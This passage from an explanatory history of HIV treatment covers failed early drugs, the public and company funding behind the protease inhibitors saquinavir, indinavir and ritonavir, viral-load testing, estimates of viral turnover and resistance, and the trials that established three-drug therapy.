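| Compound Q (trichosanthin) | Kill infected cells with a protein from the root of the Chinese cucumber | It seemed to destroy infected cells selectively in the laboratory | It caused serious neurological reactions, and no controlled trial established a benefit |
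| Soluble CD4 | Give patients free copies of the receptor, so that the virus attaches to these instead of to cells | It worked very well against laboratory strains of HIV | Virus taken directly from patients was much less sensitive to it |
| Tat inhibitor | Block a viral protein that increases the production of viral RNA | It attacked a new target and worked in infected cells in the laboratory | It had no detectable effect on the virus in patients |
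| Merck's early non-nucleoside drug (L-697,661) | Disable reverse transcriptase in a different way from AZT | It was potent and caused few side effects | Resistant virus appeared within weeks |

NCI researchers tried suramin before AZT, a reasonable choice when there was nothing else. Patients obtained AL-721, dextran sulfate and Compound Q through buyers' clubs and underground networks, and community groups studied some of them. Harrington describes such substances as lacking a clearly demonstrated and plausible way of acting on HIV. This seems a little harsh, since they had some laboratory results behind them, but those results were weak evidence that the substances would work in people.

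Soluble CD4 had a much stronger scientific basis. Weichseldorfer and colleagues explain that it binds to the site on the virus that normally attaches to a cell. Basic research had found this weak point, and companies designed a treatment to target it. The treatment failed because laboratory strains of the virus differed from the strains in patients, which few people had appreciated. The tat inhibitor was also a rational idea that failed for biological reasons.

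Merck's drug did work against the virus in patients, but only briefly. A single mutation can make HIV highly resistant to drugs of this type, so even a potent one fails quickly when a patient takes it alone. Nevirapine has the same weakness, but doctors later used it successfully in combinations, which showed that it would have been a mistake to abandon the class because monotherapy had failed.

### Convergent combination therapy

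Combining drugs that attacked the same enzyme seemed unpromising, because Broder's leukaemia example depended partly on drugs with different mechanisms. In early 1993 Yung-Kang Chow, a student in Martin Hirsch's laboratory at Harvard, and his colleagues claimed that a shared target could be an advantage. They called their approach convergent combination therapy.

They argued that each mutation that protects HIV from a drug also changes reverse transcriptase, and that the enzyme can tolerate only so many changes. If a patient took three drugs against it, the virus would need several mutations at once to survive, and together these would disable the enzyme and stop the virus from reproducing. In the laboratory, combinations such as AZT, ddI and a non-nucleoside drug appeared to eliminate HIV from cell cultures. Newspapers and magazines covered the result heavily because it suggested that doctors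 could do much more with existing drugs, and perhaps even cure the disease.

Brendan Larder of Wellcome and Emilio Emini of Merck couldn't reproduce the result. They found that HIV could become resistant to the three drugs and still multiply. The Harvard group acknowledged a laboratory error. Chow also reported that the virus eventually broke through when he grew the cultures for longer, according to Delaney, who dates the original presentation to 1992. The correction came within months of publication, largely because other laboratories had the drugs, the virus and a strong interest in checking.

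By then doctors in the United States and Europe had begun several trials of three-drug combinations, and they continued them even though Chow's theory had failed. The theory required that a virus resistant to all three drugs could not survive. But the trials still made sense as long as such a virus would take longer to appear than one resistant to a single drug, which followed from HIV's mutation rate.

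One NIH-funded trial, ACTG 193A, tested three drugs together. Its official title, given in the University of Washington's *ACTG 193*, describes three groups and a comparison of combinations with monthly alternation between drugs. The published report describes four groups, one of which took three drugs, so the organisers probably added that treatment later. The participants had CD4 counts of no more than 50 and had already taken nucleoside drugs, so they were among the hardest patients to help.

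It is hard to say how much the Harvard claim sped up research on combinations. Delaney thinks it spurred researchers to test two and three drugs together, but he also points out that combination trials were already well under way. More than 20 significant ones had finished or were in progress between 1991 and 1995. He attributes their growth mainly to new drugs becoming available, "rather than any sudden rush of new ideas". Doctors were already moving towards three-drug trials, and the Harvard paper probably made them easier to justify for a few months.

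### What the failures taught, and which were avoidable

AZT, the first HIV drug, was a disappointment, but the 1996 treatment depended on what researchers had learned from it. BW002, a short trial, had proved that blocking one of HIV's enzymes could keep people alive. AZT and drugs of the same type became part of the new combinations, in which they stayed effective much longer than they had alone. Delaney says AZT's commercial success persuaded other companies that they could make money by treating HIV. Most of this came before the largest increases in NIH funding.

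The later trials showed that drugs worked best when patients started them together, before the virus had become resistant to any of them, and that a small rise in the CD4 count did not prove that a treatment would keep people well. Researchers might have inferred both from resistance and from earlier mistakes with heart drugs, but doctors probably wouldn't have changed their practice without evidence from patients. Doctors also learned from 3TC and Merck's non-nucleoside drug not to discard a drug merely because it failed quickly on its own.

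Better trial design could have prevented some of the harm, though not the failures themselves. Researchers could have compared doses of AZT sooner and spared patients years of unnecessary anaemia. A simple absorption test could have ruled out dextran sulfate pills before large numbers of people took them. The organisers of ACTG 019 faced a harder choice, because continuing the trial would have kept people on placebo when AZT was known to delay AIDS for a while. Concorde's organisers compromised by letting doctors start AZT when they thought it necessary. A similar American trial might have settled the question of early treatment sooner and with more participants.

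The network could also have spread its effort more widely. Harrington claims that AZT at first took up almost 80 per cent of its budget, time and patients. He doesn't say how he got the figure, and there were few good alternatives in 1987. Still, several large trials in succession tested when and how to give the same weak drug.

More money could not have made a single reverse transcriptase inhibitor work for long, because resistance resulted from how HIV copies itself. It could have shown sooner that suramin was too toxic and that a tat inhibitor did nothing in patients, which no one could have known in advance, or allowed researchers to test more candidates at once. Since most drugs that enter trials fail, testing more of them is one of the better uses of a growing budget, provided chemists can supply them.

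Better trials before 1996 would have left more patients with virus that new drugs could still control, but they could not have supplied protease inhibitors. The main way they might have brought effective treatment forward was by testing nevirapine, which companies were developing in the early 1990s. If doctors had given it with AZT and ddI to people who had never taken any HIV drug, they might have discovered what three drugs could do while protease inhibitors were still in trials. They would have needed a reliable test for viral load to see the effect quickly, and the trials of the time often concentrated on people with advanced disease who had already taken AZT. Any time lost in this way came from the choice of patients and measurements, which a larger budget alone would not have changed.

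## How protease inhibitors were developed and who paid for each step

Roche's saquinavir, Abbott's ritonavir and Merck's indinavir all came from company laboratories. But the companies' chemists built on publicly funded research, much of it from before the AIDS epidemic, and Abbott's project had an NIH grant.

### What scientists knew before AIDS

Two kinds of earlier research made protease inhibitors possible, one of which was the study of retroviruses. In 1970, Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered reverse transcriptase in animal viruses. Scientists could then recognise a retrovirus by this enzyme, which helped them identify the cause of AIDS in 1983. The US government's cancer programme supported much of this research in the 1970s. Stephen Oroszlan's group at the National Cancer Institute's centre in Frederick, Maryland, grew out of this research and later did much of the early work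 on HIV protease.

The other kind of research concerned pepsin, the enzyme that digests protein in the stomach. Pepsin belongs to a family called the aspartyl proteases, which cut proteins using two aspartic acids, each within the short amino acid sequence Asp-Thr-Gly. Blundell (2017), in *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*, recalls how scientists worked out the family's structure. J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot took the first good X-ray pictures of a pepsin crystal in 1934. Companies later became interested in using similar enzymes from fungi to make cheese, which led to the first detailed structures by 1977. The two halves of the molecule looked so alike that in 1978 Blundell and his colleagues proposed that it had evolved from a protein half the size that worked in pairs.

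Drug companies were interested in the aspartic proteases because this family includes renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. From the late 1970s, Blundell's laboratory in London exchanged results with Pfizer, Merck and other companies that wanted to block renin. The companies' chemists learned to imitate a protein chain as the enzyme cuts it, and to replace the bond that the enzyme would break. They had most of the method for designing an HIV protease inhibitor before they knew that HIV had a suitable protease.

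### Finding the target

In 1985 Toh and colleagues reported the Asp-Thr-Gly sequence in the proteases of retroviruses. HIV's protease has only 99 amino acids and one copy of the sequence, so two identical molecules must join to make a working enzyme. This paired enzyme closely resembled the ancestor that Blundell's group had proposed. Chemists could therefore guess, without seeing the enzyme's structure, that molecules similar to renin inhibitors might block it.

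NIH scientists filed a patent on using protease inhibitors against HIV in 1987, according to Delaney. Weber, Wang and Harrison (2021), in *HIV Protease*, credit Oroszlan's group with much of the basic work, though their review is partly a tribute to him. The group located the gene for the enzyme and the places where the enzyme cuts HIV's proteins. It also made an artificial copy of the gene so that bacteria could produce the enzyme, purified the enzyme, and devised a test of its activity. Chemists need both the enzyme and such a test to find out whether a compound works. Companies could do some of this themselves. Pfizer, for example, produced its own HIV protease for its collaboration with Blundell.

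Researchers were still unsure whether HIV needed its protease. In 1988 Nancy Kohl and her colleagues at Merck changed the aspartic acid at the enzyme's cutting site. The altered virus released particles whose proteins remained uncut, and these particles could not infect cells. A drug that blocked the protease should have the same effect.

Three groups determined the enzyme's structure in 1989. Manuel Navia's group at Merck was first. Alexander Wlodawer's group at NCI and Blundell's in London then independently corrected part of Merck's structure, and later that year researchers published a structure with an inhibitor in place. (Delaney dates Merck's structure to 1988, which seems to be a slip.)

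Delaney calls the protease structure a critical breakthrough, and Weber and colleagues write that saquinavir and the drugs after it were designed from such structures. This is doubtful for saquinavir, because Roche had a compound it considered good enough to develop by 1989, the year the structures appeared, so most of the design must have come earlier. The structures could have helped much more with indinavir and ritonavir, which came later.

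### From an inhibitor to a pill

The first HIV protease inhibitors were close relatives of renin inhibitors and made poor medicines. Hoetelmans, Meenhorst and colleagues explain in *Clinical pharmacology of HIV protease inhibitors* that these compounds resembled short pieces of protein. The body's enzymes broke them down, the liver removed them quickly, and they dissolved poorly in both water and fat, so little of a swallowed dose reached the blood. Chemists made the molecules smaller and more soluble, but this usually weakened their effect on the virus.

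An inhibitor also had to avoid blocking the body's own aspartyl proteases, which differ from HIV protease in two ways that chemists could exploit. HIV protease can cut a protein chain just before the amino acid proline, which is unusual, and Roche designed saquinavir to imitate a chain at such a cut, according to *Current and Novel Inhibitors of HIV Protease*. HIV protease is also symmetrical, with two identical halves, while the human enzymes are not, so Abbott's chemists designed symmetrical molecules that fitted the viral enzyme better than the human ones.

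Companies then had to manufacture the drugs in very large amounts. A patient on indinavir took 2,400 milligrams a day, nearly five times the later, reduced AZT dose of 500 milligrams. Supplying 10,000 patients for a year would take almost nine tonnes. Indinavir is also hard to make. Five of the carbon atoms in its molecule can each have their attached groups arranged in two mirror-image ways, which gives 32 possible versions, and Merck had to produce the right one.

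### Roche and saquinavir

Roche set out in 1986 to develop a protease inhibitor within four years. David Clough led the project, which drew on the company's experience with a blood pressure drug that blocks a different protease. The team had its candidate by 1989, when few AIDS researchers had heard of protease inhibitors. Roche then spent about six more years on testing and development before the drug reached the market.

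Saquinavir was very active against HIV in the laboratory, but only about 4 per cent of a dose taken with food reached the blood, or about 24 milligrams of a 600-milligram dose. On an empty stomach, the amount was 18 times lower. The body absorbed little of the drug, and the liver broke down much of what was absorbed.

The early trials of saquinavir alone show how much this mattered. Hoetelmans and colleagues report a trial of 49 people who had never taken HIV drugs. Ten of them took 600 milligrams three times a day, the dose that Roche later sold. Their average viral load fell to about a fifth of its starting level, but after 16 weeks it was almost back to that level. In another trial, 20 people took four times as much. Their viral load fell to less than a twentieth of its starting level, and after 24 weeks it was still about a seventh.

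These groups were small, and the patients in the two trials differed. But the results support activists' argument that Roche had chosen too low a dose. They also suggest that poor absorption was the drug's main weakness, since saquinavir worked much better when more of it got into the blood.

Even at the lower dose, saquinavir helped patients when taken with another drug. Roche, which had chosen the drug's target in 1986, tested it in 940 people who had already taken AZT. Those who took saquinavir with ddC had a 72 per cent lower risk of death than those who took ddC alone, although the margin of error was wide. Saquinavir alone was no better than ddC alone.

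NIH helped to evaluate Roche's drug, because NIAID's network ran the trial whose results started the dispute of 1994.

### Merck and indinavir

Merck also started in 1986, and its scientists did two of the most important experiments, which proved that HIV needs its protease and determined the enzyme's structure for the first time. They then searched the company's compounds for one that blocked the enzyme. Despite this strong start, Merck was the last of the three companies to apply for approval.

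Merck scientists told Delaney that they tested indinavir alone partly because they wanted a major advance rather than a small improvement on existing drugs. In 1992 and 1993, the drug suppressed the virus almost completely for several months, and they began to hope that a single drug could control HIV. Then, in 1993, the virus started to return in a few patients.

Merck had to change its plans and test indinavir with two other drugs. The company could perhaps have started such trials sooner, because researchers already knew that HIV became resistant to AZT. Delaney finds the delay surprising in retrospect but understandable, since indinavir was much stronger than earlier drugs and nobody knew how easily HIV could become resistant to it.

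A larger NIH budget could hardly have solved Merck's problems with resistance and manufacturing. NIH could have paid for more combination trials, but only if Merck had been willing and able to supply the drug.

### Abbott and ritonavir

Abbott's programme depended more directly on public money. John Erickson, who started it, described its origins at a public meeting in May 2004 (NIH, 2004). In 1986 NIAID had set up a programme for companies, universities and government laboratories to search for HIV drugs together. In 1988 NIAID gave Abbott a grant to study HIV protease and ways to block it. Erickson used the money to recruit a team.

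The size of the grant is well established because Abbott itself reported it. Jeffrey Leiden, who ran Abbott's drug business, put it at about $694,000 a year from 1988 to 1993, or $3.474 million in all, in *Abbott Laboratories Comments at NIH Public Meeting Regarding Norvir* (2004). Norvir is the brand name of ritonavir. One year of the grant was about 0.15 per cent of what NIH committed to AIDS research in 1988.

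Erickson thought Abbott would probably not have paid for the project at that time without the grant's money and prestige. Few companies were interested in HIV in the late 1980s, and the grant let his team take a risk that Abbott's managers weren't ready to take. He said no one could know whether ritonavir would exist without the grant. He had left Abbott in 1991 to work for NCI, and by 2004 he ran a company developing HIV drugs, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But he knew the programme at first hand and had no obvious reason to play down what Abbott had contributed while he was leading its research.

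The government offered help again when Abbott had its first candidate, A-77003. The compound blocked HIV strongly but did not work as a pill. Erickson's team wanted to test it anyway, because nobody knew whether blocking protease would help patients. Abbott doubted that an intravenous drug would earn enough to justify the expense. In 1991 NCI and NIAID agreed to run and fully fund the compound's development through phase 2 trials, while Abbott supplied the drug. A-77003 failed in early phase 1, so this help didn't lead directly to a treatment.

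Abbott's chemists then found ritonavir, which patients could take by mouth. In two short trials, ritonavir alone strongly suppressed the virus, but the virus began to return when researchers extended the trials to 12 weeks. Abbott then began the large trial that showed ritonavir could prevent deaths.

Ritonavir proved useful in a way nobody had planned when NIAID awarded the grant. It blocks the liver enzymes that break down both ritonavir and many other drugs. The full dose of 1,200 milligrams a day often caused bad side effects, but doctors later found that 100 or 200 milligrams could keep another protease inhibitor in the blood for longer. Abbott's drug thus made up for the main weakness of Roche's.

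### What the government and Abbott each spent on ritonavir

The best evidence about who paid for ritonavir is in six patents, each of which states that Abbott made the invention with support from the NIAID grant. These patents became part of a dispute over ritonavir's price after Abbott raised it fivefold in December 2003. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a company may own an invention it made with federal money, but the government can in some circumstances make it license the invention to others. Essential Inventions asked the government to use this power on the six patents in its *Petition to Use Authority Under Bayh-Dole Act to Promote Access to Ritonavir* (2004).

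NIH refused, because Abbott had made ritonavir widely available and NIH thought Congress should deal with drug prices. But NIH's *In the Case of Norvir* says that Abbott developed the drug from 1988 through 1993 "partly through the use of Federal funds".

The petition gets some dates wrong. It says ritonavir won approval four years after Abbott received the grant, but it also dates the grant to 1988, eight years before approval. It says less than a year passed between the filing of the key patents and approval. The *Patent Landscape Report on Ritonavir* from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, dates the first filing to July 1994, about 20 months before approval. These mistakes make the drug's development look faster, and therefore cheaper, than it was.

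Leiden said that Abbott spent more than $300 million on discovering and developing ritonavir. If so, the company spent at least $86 for every dollar of the grant. James Love, the president of Essential Inventions, disputed Leiden's claim in a reply published the following month. In *How much has the public invested in ritonavir*, Love (2004) pointed out that fewer than 1,600 patients took part in the trials that led to approval. Even at a generous $24,000 per patient, those trials would have cost about $38 million.

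Abbott didn't say in its statement how it had arrived at $300 million, and the sum may include trials run after approval. Love's estimate covers only the trials before approval, so it leaves out chemistry and manufacturing. Abbott probably spent an amount between these two figures to bring ritonavir to market in 1996, and in any case much more than the grant.

Love also argued for a larger public share by counting 618 other NIH grants and 62 NIH-sponsored trials that mentioned ritonavir. Many must have come after Abbott discovered the drug, so they can't have helped to produce it. He argued more convincingly that NIH paid for many projects that failed, and that the cost of a success should include a share of those failures. But Abbott had failures too, so this adjustment raises both sides' costs.

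General estimates of public and private shares help little here. An article in *The Economist*, which NIH reproduced with the testimony, claimed that each dollar of academic invention needs more than $10,000 of private capital to reach the market. At that rate, Abbott would have had to spend about $35 billion on ritonavir. Counting patents, by contrast, makes the public share look large. KEI's *USPTO issued patents mentioning ritonavir in a patent claim* lists some 42 Abbott patents that mention the NIH contracts, but a patent notice shows only that federal money supported the work, not how much it mattered.

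If Erickson is right, the grant mattered mainly because it came early and got the ritonavir project started before the rest of the $300 million was spent. Companies often pay for projects that already have a promising compound, but they are less likely to pay for a new team working on an unproven target, as the NIAID grant did.

Around 1995, Abbott ended its collaboration with Erickson, who was by then studying resistance to ritonavir at NCI. He said the company feared that people with AIDS would see the government's role and press for a low price. Former senator Birch Bayh, who had co-sponsored the 1980 law, said at the same meeting that companies had withdrawn from joint projects after NIH began to require reasonable prices in 1989. Bayh was defending his law against price controls, but his account is consistent with Erickson's.

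### Each step and its source of money

The table below lists the main steps in order. For university research, the funding entries are inferred from where the scientists worked. "Before" means before October 1985.

| Step | Date | Who did it | Who paid | Before the surge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of reverse transcriptase | 1970 | Temin; Baltimore | Mainly public funds | Before |
| First structures of enzymes in the pepsin family | 1977 | University groups | Mainly public funds, with interest from industry | Before |
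| Design of renin inhibitors | Late 1970s onwards | Universities and drug companies | Both | Mostly before |
| Recognition that retroviruses have an aspartyl protease | 1985 | Toh and colleagues | Mainly public funds | Before |
| Start of the Roche and Merck programmes | 1986 | Roche; Merck | The companies | During, but private |
| Gene, supply and activity test for HIV protease | Late 1980s | Oroszlan's group at NCI, among others | NIH and companies | During |
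| Proof that HIV needs its protease | 1988 | Kohl's group at Merck | Merck | During, but private |
| Structure of HIV protease | 1989 | Merck; NCI; Blundell's group with Pfizer | Merck; NIH; British funds and Pfizer | During |
| Saquinavir chosen for development | By 1989 | Roche | Roche | During, but private |
| Abbott's protease research, leading to ritonavir | 1988–1993 | Abbott | Abbott, with $3.5 million from NIAID | Began during |
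| Plan to develop A-77003 | 1991 | Abbott, NCI and NIAID | Mostly NIH | Just after |
| First trials of indinavir | 1992–1993 | Merck | Merck | After, and private |

### Two ways to read the record

The table can support the view that the surge contributed little to the development of protease inhibitors. Roche and Merck began their programmes in 1986. NIH had committed a total of only $133 million to AIDS by the end of September 1985, and very little of that could have gone to protease research. Merck scientists then proved that protease mattered as a target and determined its first structure. Companies created all three drugs, and there is no sign that an NIH grant paid for the discovery of saquinavir or indinavir.

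On the other view, the companies could move quickly because publicly funded scientists had already done the slowest part of the research. University scientists had spent decades studying retroviruses and the pepsin family of enzymes before anyone could sell a drug based on their results. NCI and Burroughs Wellcome had shown in 1985 that a drug could block HIV in the laboratory. NCI scientists then helped describe the protease and correct its structure, and a public grant helped Abbott start its work. Blundell, who worked with both universities and companies, found that ideas, enzymes and methods moved in both directions, and he rejects the idea that discoveries simply pass from universities to industry.

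Roche and Merck started work on protease inhibitors before AZT went on sale in 1987, so the drug's commercial success can't explain why they began. Its sales may well have encouraged them to continue through several expensive years without a product, and may have brought in other companies.

Both views are largely right, but they concern different funding. Protease inhibitors depended on public science, but most of the public science that Roche and Merck needed in 1986 was older than the surge, and the US government had paid for only some of it. If NIH had kept its AIDS budget at the 1985 level, the two companies would still have known about renin, Toh's result and the laboratory success of AZT, and would probably have started their programmes anyway.

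There is a stronger case that the funding surge helped produce ritonavir. NIAID set up its drug discovery programme in the first years of rapid growth and made the award to Abbott midway through them. But ritonavir reached the market only 12 days before indinavir. Without Abbott's work, patients would still have had a strong protease inhibitor in March 1996, unless competition from Abbott sped up Merck's work. That is possible, because the head of the FDA asked both companies to submit their data for the same meeting.

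The grant may still have been an excellent use of $3.5 million. It helped to produce a drug that prevented deaths and later made other protease inhibitors work better. NIAID couldn't have known in 1988 which of its drug discovery projects would succeed, so it had to support several. These projects cost little compared with the trials network, and NIH could have afforded them with a much smaller funding increase than it received.

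## How three-drug treatment was tested and shown to work

Merck and Abbott each had a protease inhibitor that, taken alone, strongly suppressed HIV at first but then began to fail. Adding two more drugs made the effect last. Researchers showed this between 1995 and 1997, much faster than they had shown the limits of AZT, largely because they could now measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood.

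### How viral-load tests work

A millilitre of plasma from an untreated patient typically contains tens of thousands of copies of HIV RNA, far too few to measure directly. Two companies developed different ways to measure them. Hoffmann-La Roche's test copies the RNA into DNA, then doubles the DNA repeatedly using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). Thirty doublings turn one molecule into about a billion. To calculate how much virus was in the sample, the laboratory puts a known amount of another sequence through the same process and compares the two results.

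Chiron's branched DNA test amplifies the signal from viral RNA without increasing the amount of RNA. Short probes attach a DNA molecule with many branches to the viral RNA, and enzymes on the branches produce light, so more virus means more light. According to *A Sensitive Branched DNA HIV-1 Signal Amplification Viral Load Assay* (Baumeister, Zhang and colleagues, 2012), a later version still needed 16 to 18 hours of incubation, which is much less time than a trial that counts deaths takes.

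Delaney mentions a pilot study, presented in Paris in 1989, which suggested that the amount of virus in the blood could show how strong a drug was and predict how patients would fare. Laboratories had no agreed way to measure it for years afterwards. The first commercial tests became available by early 1995.

Companies developed the viral-load tests, and a publicly funded study helped to show that they were useful. John Mellors and his colleagues found that a single viral-load measurement helped to predict a person's risk of AIDS, and that several measurements predicted it better. They used the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, which four American universities had started with NIH funding in 1983, before the surge in research funding.

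Viral load tests saved time because every patient in a trial provided a result within weeks. In Concorde, the large European trial of early AZT, 172 of 1,749 people died in about three years, so most participants provided little information about survival. A strong drug lowers the viral load more than tenfold in two weeks. If resistance develops, the viral load rises again, often within months and long before the patient becomes ill.

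Viral load was still a surrogate marker, and researchers had already drawn wrong conclusions from another one, CD4 counts. They had to show that patients whose viral load fell also lived longer. In the meantime, they could use viral load tests to measure how fast the virus multiplied.

### How fast the virus multiplies

In 1993 Anthony Fauci's and Ashley Haase's groups found that HIV continuously reproduces in lymph tissue, even during the years when infected people usually feel well. The lack of symptoms had made it easy to assume that the virus was fairly inactive during that time. Nobody yet knew how much virus the body was producing.

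Two groups reported how fast the body removes HIV in the same issue of *Nature* in January 1995. They reasoned that if a patient's viral load is stable, the body must be removing virus as fast as infected cells produce it. A drug that suddenly stops most new infections upsets this balance, and the speed at which the viral load then falls shows how fast the body was removing virus before treatment.

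In *Rapid turnover of plasma virions and CD4 lymphocytes in HIV-1 infection* (1995), Ho, Neumann and colleagues gave ritonavir to 20 patients. Over the first two weeks, the patients' viral loads fell by a factor of 11 to 275, and by 66 on average. The virus in the blood halved every 2.1 days on average, and the rate did not depend on how advanced the disease was.

A half-life of about two days means the body removes virus at a rate of 0.34 per day. The average patient had 134,000 virus particles per millilitre, so the body removed about 46,000 per millilitre each day. If the virus was spread through about 15 litres of plasma and tissue fluid, this comes to about 680 million particles a day, which matches the published average. This figure was a minimum estimate, because ritonavir didn't stop virus production completely or at once.

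Wei and colleagues (1995), in *Viral dynamics in human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection*, studied 22 patients who took ritonavir, indinavir or nevirapine. They found a half-life of 2.0 days with all three drugs, so the result was not peculiar to one of them. In four patients on nevirapine, they also tracked resistance by sequencing the gene for reverse transcriptase. Resistant virus almost completely replaced the original virus in the plasma within two to four weeks.

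These experiments still couldn't separate the removal of virus particles from the death of the cells that produced them. To do that, Perelson and colleagues gave five patients ritonavir in 1996 and took blood every two hours at first. Their paper, *HIV-1 Dynamics In Vivo*, reports that infected cells lived about 2.2 days once they were producing virus, and virus particles lasted about 0.3 days.

| Study | Patients | Drug | Half-life | Virus particles produced per day |
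|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 1995 | 20 | Ritonavir | 2.1 days | 680 million |
| Wei and colleagues, 1995 | 22 | Ritonavir, indinavir or nevirapine | 2.0 days | About 110 million |
| Perelson and colleagues, 1996 | 5 | Ritonavir | 1.6 days for infected cells, 0.24 days for particles | 10.3 billion |

The estimates of daily virus production differ by a factor of almost 100, but the measurements behind them largely agree. Wei and colleagues counted only the virus in three litres of plasma, while Ho and colleagues included the fluid in the tissues. The estimate of ten billion is higher mainly because it uses a much faster rate of particle removal. Even ten billion may be too low, because faster removal at the same viral load means faster production, and later research put the half-life of a particle at about 45 minutes, according to *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*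 (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013).

Both 1995 papers also estimated that the body lost and replaced about two billion CD4 cells a day. Ho and colleagues compared this to a sink with the tap and drain both open, which empties once the tap can't keep up. Delaney notes that the papers' conclusions about CD4 cells became controversial, but their conclusion that the virus is produced rapidly held up.

Public and private money paid for both studies. Ho and colleagues thank Abbott, NIH, Los Alamos National Laboratory and private foundations, among others. Wei and colleagues thank NIH, the US Army, the Wellcome Trust and Boehringer Ingelheim, which developed nevirapine. Both experiments depended on strong new drugs from companies, because AZT would have lowered the viral load too little to show the pattern as clearly.

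### Why one drug fails and three can hold

Reverse transcriptase copies HIV's RNA into DNA about once for each cell the virus infects, and it makes errors as it copies. To estimate how often resistance arises, we therefore need the number of cells infected each day rather than the number of virus particles, most of which never infect a cell. Perelson and Ribeiro put the number at about 100 million cells a day.

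At about 3 errors per 100,000 letters, each new copy of the 10,000-letter genome has 0.3 errors on average. If the errors are independent, 26 per cent of copies have at least one. (Perelson and Ribeiro give about 20 per cent, because they count only the errors that replace one letter with another.)

The table below shows how many mutants this produces each day in an untreated patient. The second column covers mutations anywhere in the genome. The third covers copies with changes in one, two or three particular letters, such as those that would make the virus resistant to certain drugs.

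| Mutations | New copies per day with exactly this many | New copies per day with changes at these particular letters | Average wait for one such copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22 million | 3,000 | 29 seconds |
| Two | 3.3 million | 0.09 | 11 days |
| Three | 330,000 | 0.0000027 | About 1,000 years |

Viruses with three mutations are common, but any particular set of three is extremely rare. The waits are longer still if each letter has to change to one specific other letter. If the three replacements are equally likely, the wait is about a minute and a half for one mutation, 100 days for two and 27,000 years for three.

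If a single mutation is enough to defeat each drug, as with nevirapine, virus resistant to any one drug is almost certainly present before treatment starts. The drug kills off the susceptible virus, and the resistant virus takes over within weeks, as Wei and colleagues observed. Virus resistant to two drugs has probably arisen many times during years of infection, although it may have died out. Virus resistant to all three probably doesn't exist in that patient.

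Treatment also makes new mutants rarer. If three drugs together prevent 99 per cent of new infections, a million cells become infected each day instead of 100 million, and every wait in the table becomes 100 times as long.

AZT and the protease inhibitors usually fail only after HIV has acquired several mutations, which makes them harder to resist than some other drugs, but they still aren't safe to use alone. When a patient takes only one of them, the virus keeps multiplying, and a virus with the first mutation reproduces slightly better than the rest. Its descendants become common, and one of them acquires the next mutation, so the mutations don't all have to occur at once. Three drugs give lasting protection only if they suppress the virus well enough to prevent this gradual accumulation.

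The calculation also leaves out several things that could change the result considerably:

- It assumes that each mutation defeats only one drug. If the same mutation defeats two, the virus needs fewer changes.
- It counts only new mutants and ignores their descendants. If mutant lines survive for ten generations on average, each single mutation becomes about 10 times as common, pairs 100 times and triples 1,000 times. The wait for a triple mutant then falls from 1,000 years to about one.
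- It treats every infected cell as equally likely to leave descendants. *Loss and recovery of genetic diversity in adapting populations of HIV* describes evidence that the effective population is much smaller, because patients differed greatly in how much resistant virus they had before treatment. This would make dangerous combinations rarer.
- It assumes that all three drugs reach every infected cell. In a tissue that only one drug reaches, the virus faces only one drug.

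These waiting times are therefore rough estimates, and the figure of 1,000 years should not be taken literally. But each additional drug the virus has to resist makes escape much less likely, by a factor of thousands in the simplest case, and that conclusion holds even if the assumptions are fairly far off.

Patients lost much of this protection if they had already taken AZT or similar drugs one at a time. If the virus already resisted one of the three drugs, the patient was in effect taking only two. Many people were in this position. A laboratory in Amsterdam found resistance mutations in up to 88 per cent of the reverse transcriptase genes it examined in 1996, according to *Translational HIV-1 research*. The laboratory probably tested mostly patients whose treatment was failing, so the share among all patients was presumably lower.

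Researchers began testing three-drug combinations before they had these measurements. Delaney writes that three-drug studies were becoming the norm by the summer of 1993, a year and a half before the *Nature* papers. Merck had turned to combinations because indinavir alone had begun to fail. The new calculations explained why three drugs should work and gave doctors more confidence that the effect would last.

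### Merck 035

The first convincing result came from study 035, a small trial sponsored by Merck and run by doctors at several American universities. They enrolled 97 people who had taken AZT for at least six months but had never taken 3TC or a protease inhibitor, and randomly assigned them to indinavir alone, AZT with 3TC, or all three drugs.

The investigators presented early results at a conference in Washington at the beginning of 1996. Isada (1996) reports in *Protease inhibitors* that viral load fell by 98 per cent with three drugs and 78 per cent with two. CD4 counts rose by 100 cells with three drugs and 33 with two.

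In a 1997 paper, Roy Gulick and his colleagues reported that after 24 weeks, viral load had fallen below 500 copies in 28 of 31 patients taking three drugs, 12 of 28 taking indinavir alone, and none of 30 taking AZT and 3TC. The effect of the three drugs lasted for up to a year in the patients followed that long.

About 30 patients per group were enough to reveal such a difference because researchers did not have to wait for deaths, but the trial couldn't show that three drugs kept people alive. It also showed that a combination could still work in patients who had already taken AZT, probably because the other two drugs were new to them.

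### Abbott's survival trial

Abbott's trial of ritonavir in 1,090 people with advanced disease provided the first evidence that a protease inhibitor could prevent deaths. TAG had recommended the trial's design. Participants took ritonavir or a placebo, either alone or with one or two other drugs, and could change those other drugs after 16 weeks.

Isada reports the first results, from early 1996. An estimated 5.5 per cent of patients on ritonavir had died by six months, compared with 10.1 per cent on placebo. Seventeen per cent of patients on ritonavir had developed a new AIDS-related illness or died, compared with 34 per cent on placebo. Other reports of the trial give somewhat lower death rates for both groups, but also show that ritonavir cut deaths by nearly half.

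Many participants took fewer than three drugs, so the trial did not specifically test three-drug treatment. Delaney reports that patients who were on no other treatment when they joined, and so took ritonavir alone, got no such benefit. This finding comes from only part of the trial, so it is less certain than the overall result, but it is what we would expect if the virus quickly became resistant to a single drug.

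Abbott's result also helped settle whether viral load was a useful marker, since ritonavir had reduced viral load in short trials and had now reduced deaths. In mid-1996 Isada noted that every other protease inhibitor trial had so far reported only surrogate markers. He thought three drugs including ritonavir were reasonable for patients with fewer than 100 CD4 cells, but was less sure about healthier patients.

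### ACTG 320

An NIH trial, ACTG 320, proved that three drugs saved more lives than two. NIAID's AIDS Clinical Trials Group ran it with public money, and the drugs' manufacturers supplied the medicines. The trial enrolled 1,156 people who had no more than 200 CD4 cells per cubic millimeter of blood and had taken AZT but neither 3TC nor a protease inhibitor. Half took AZT and 3TC, and the other half took both drugs plus indinavir. Patients who couldn't tolerate AZT could take d4T instead.

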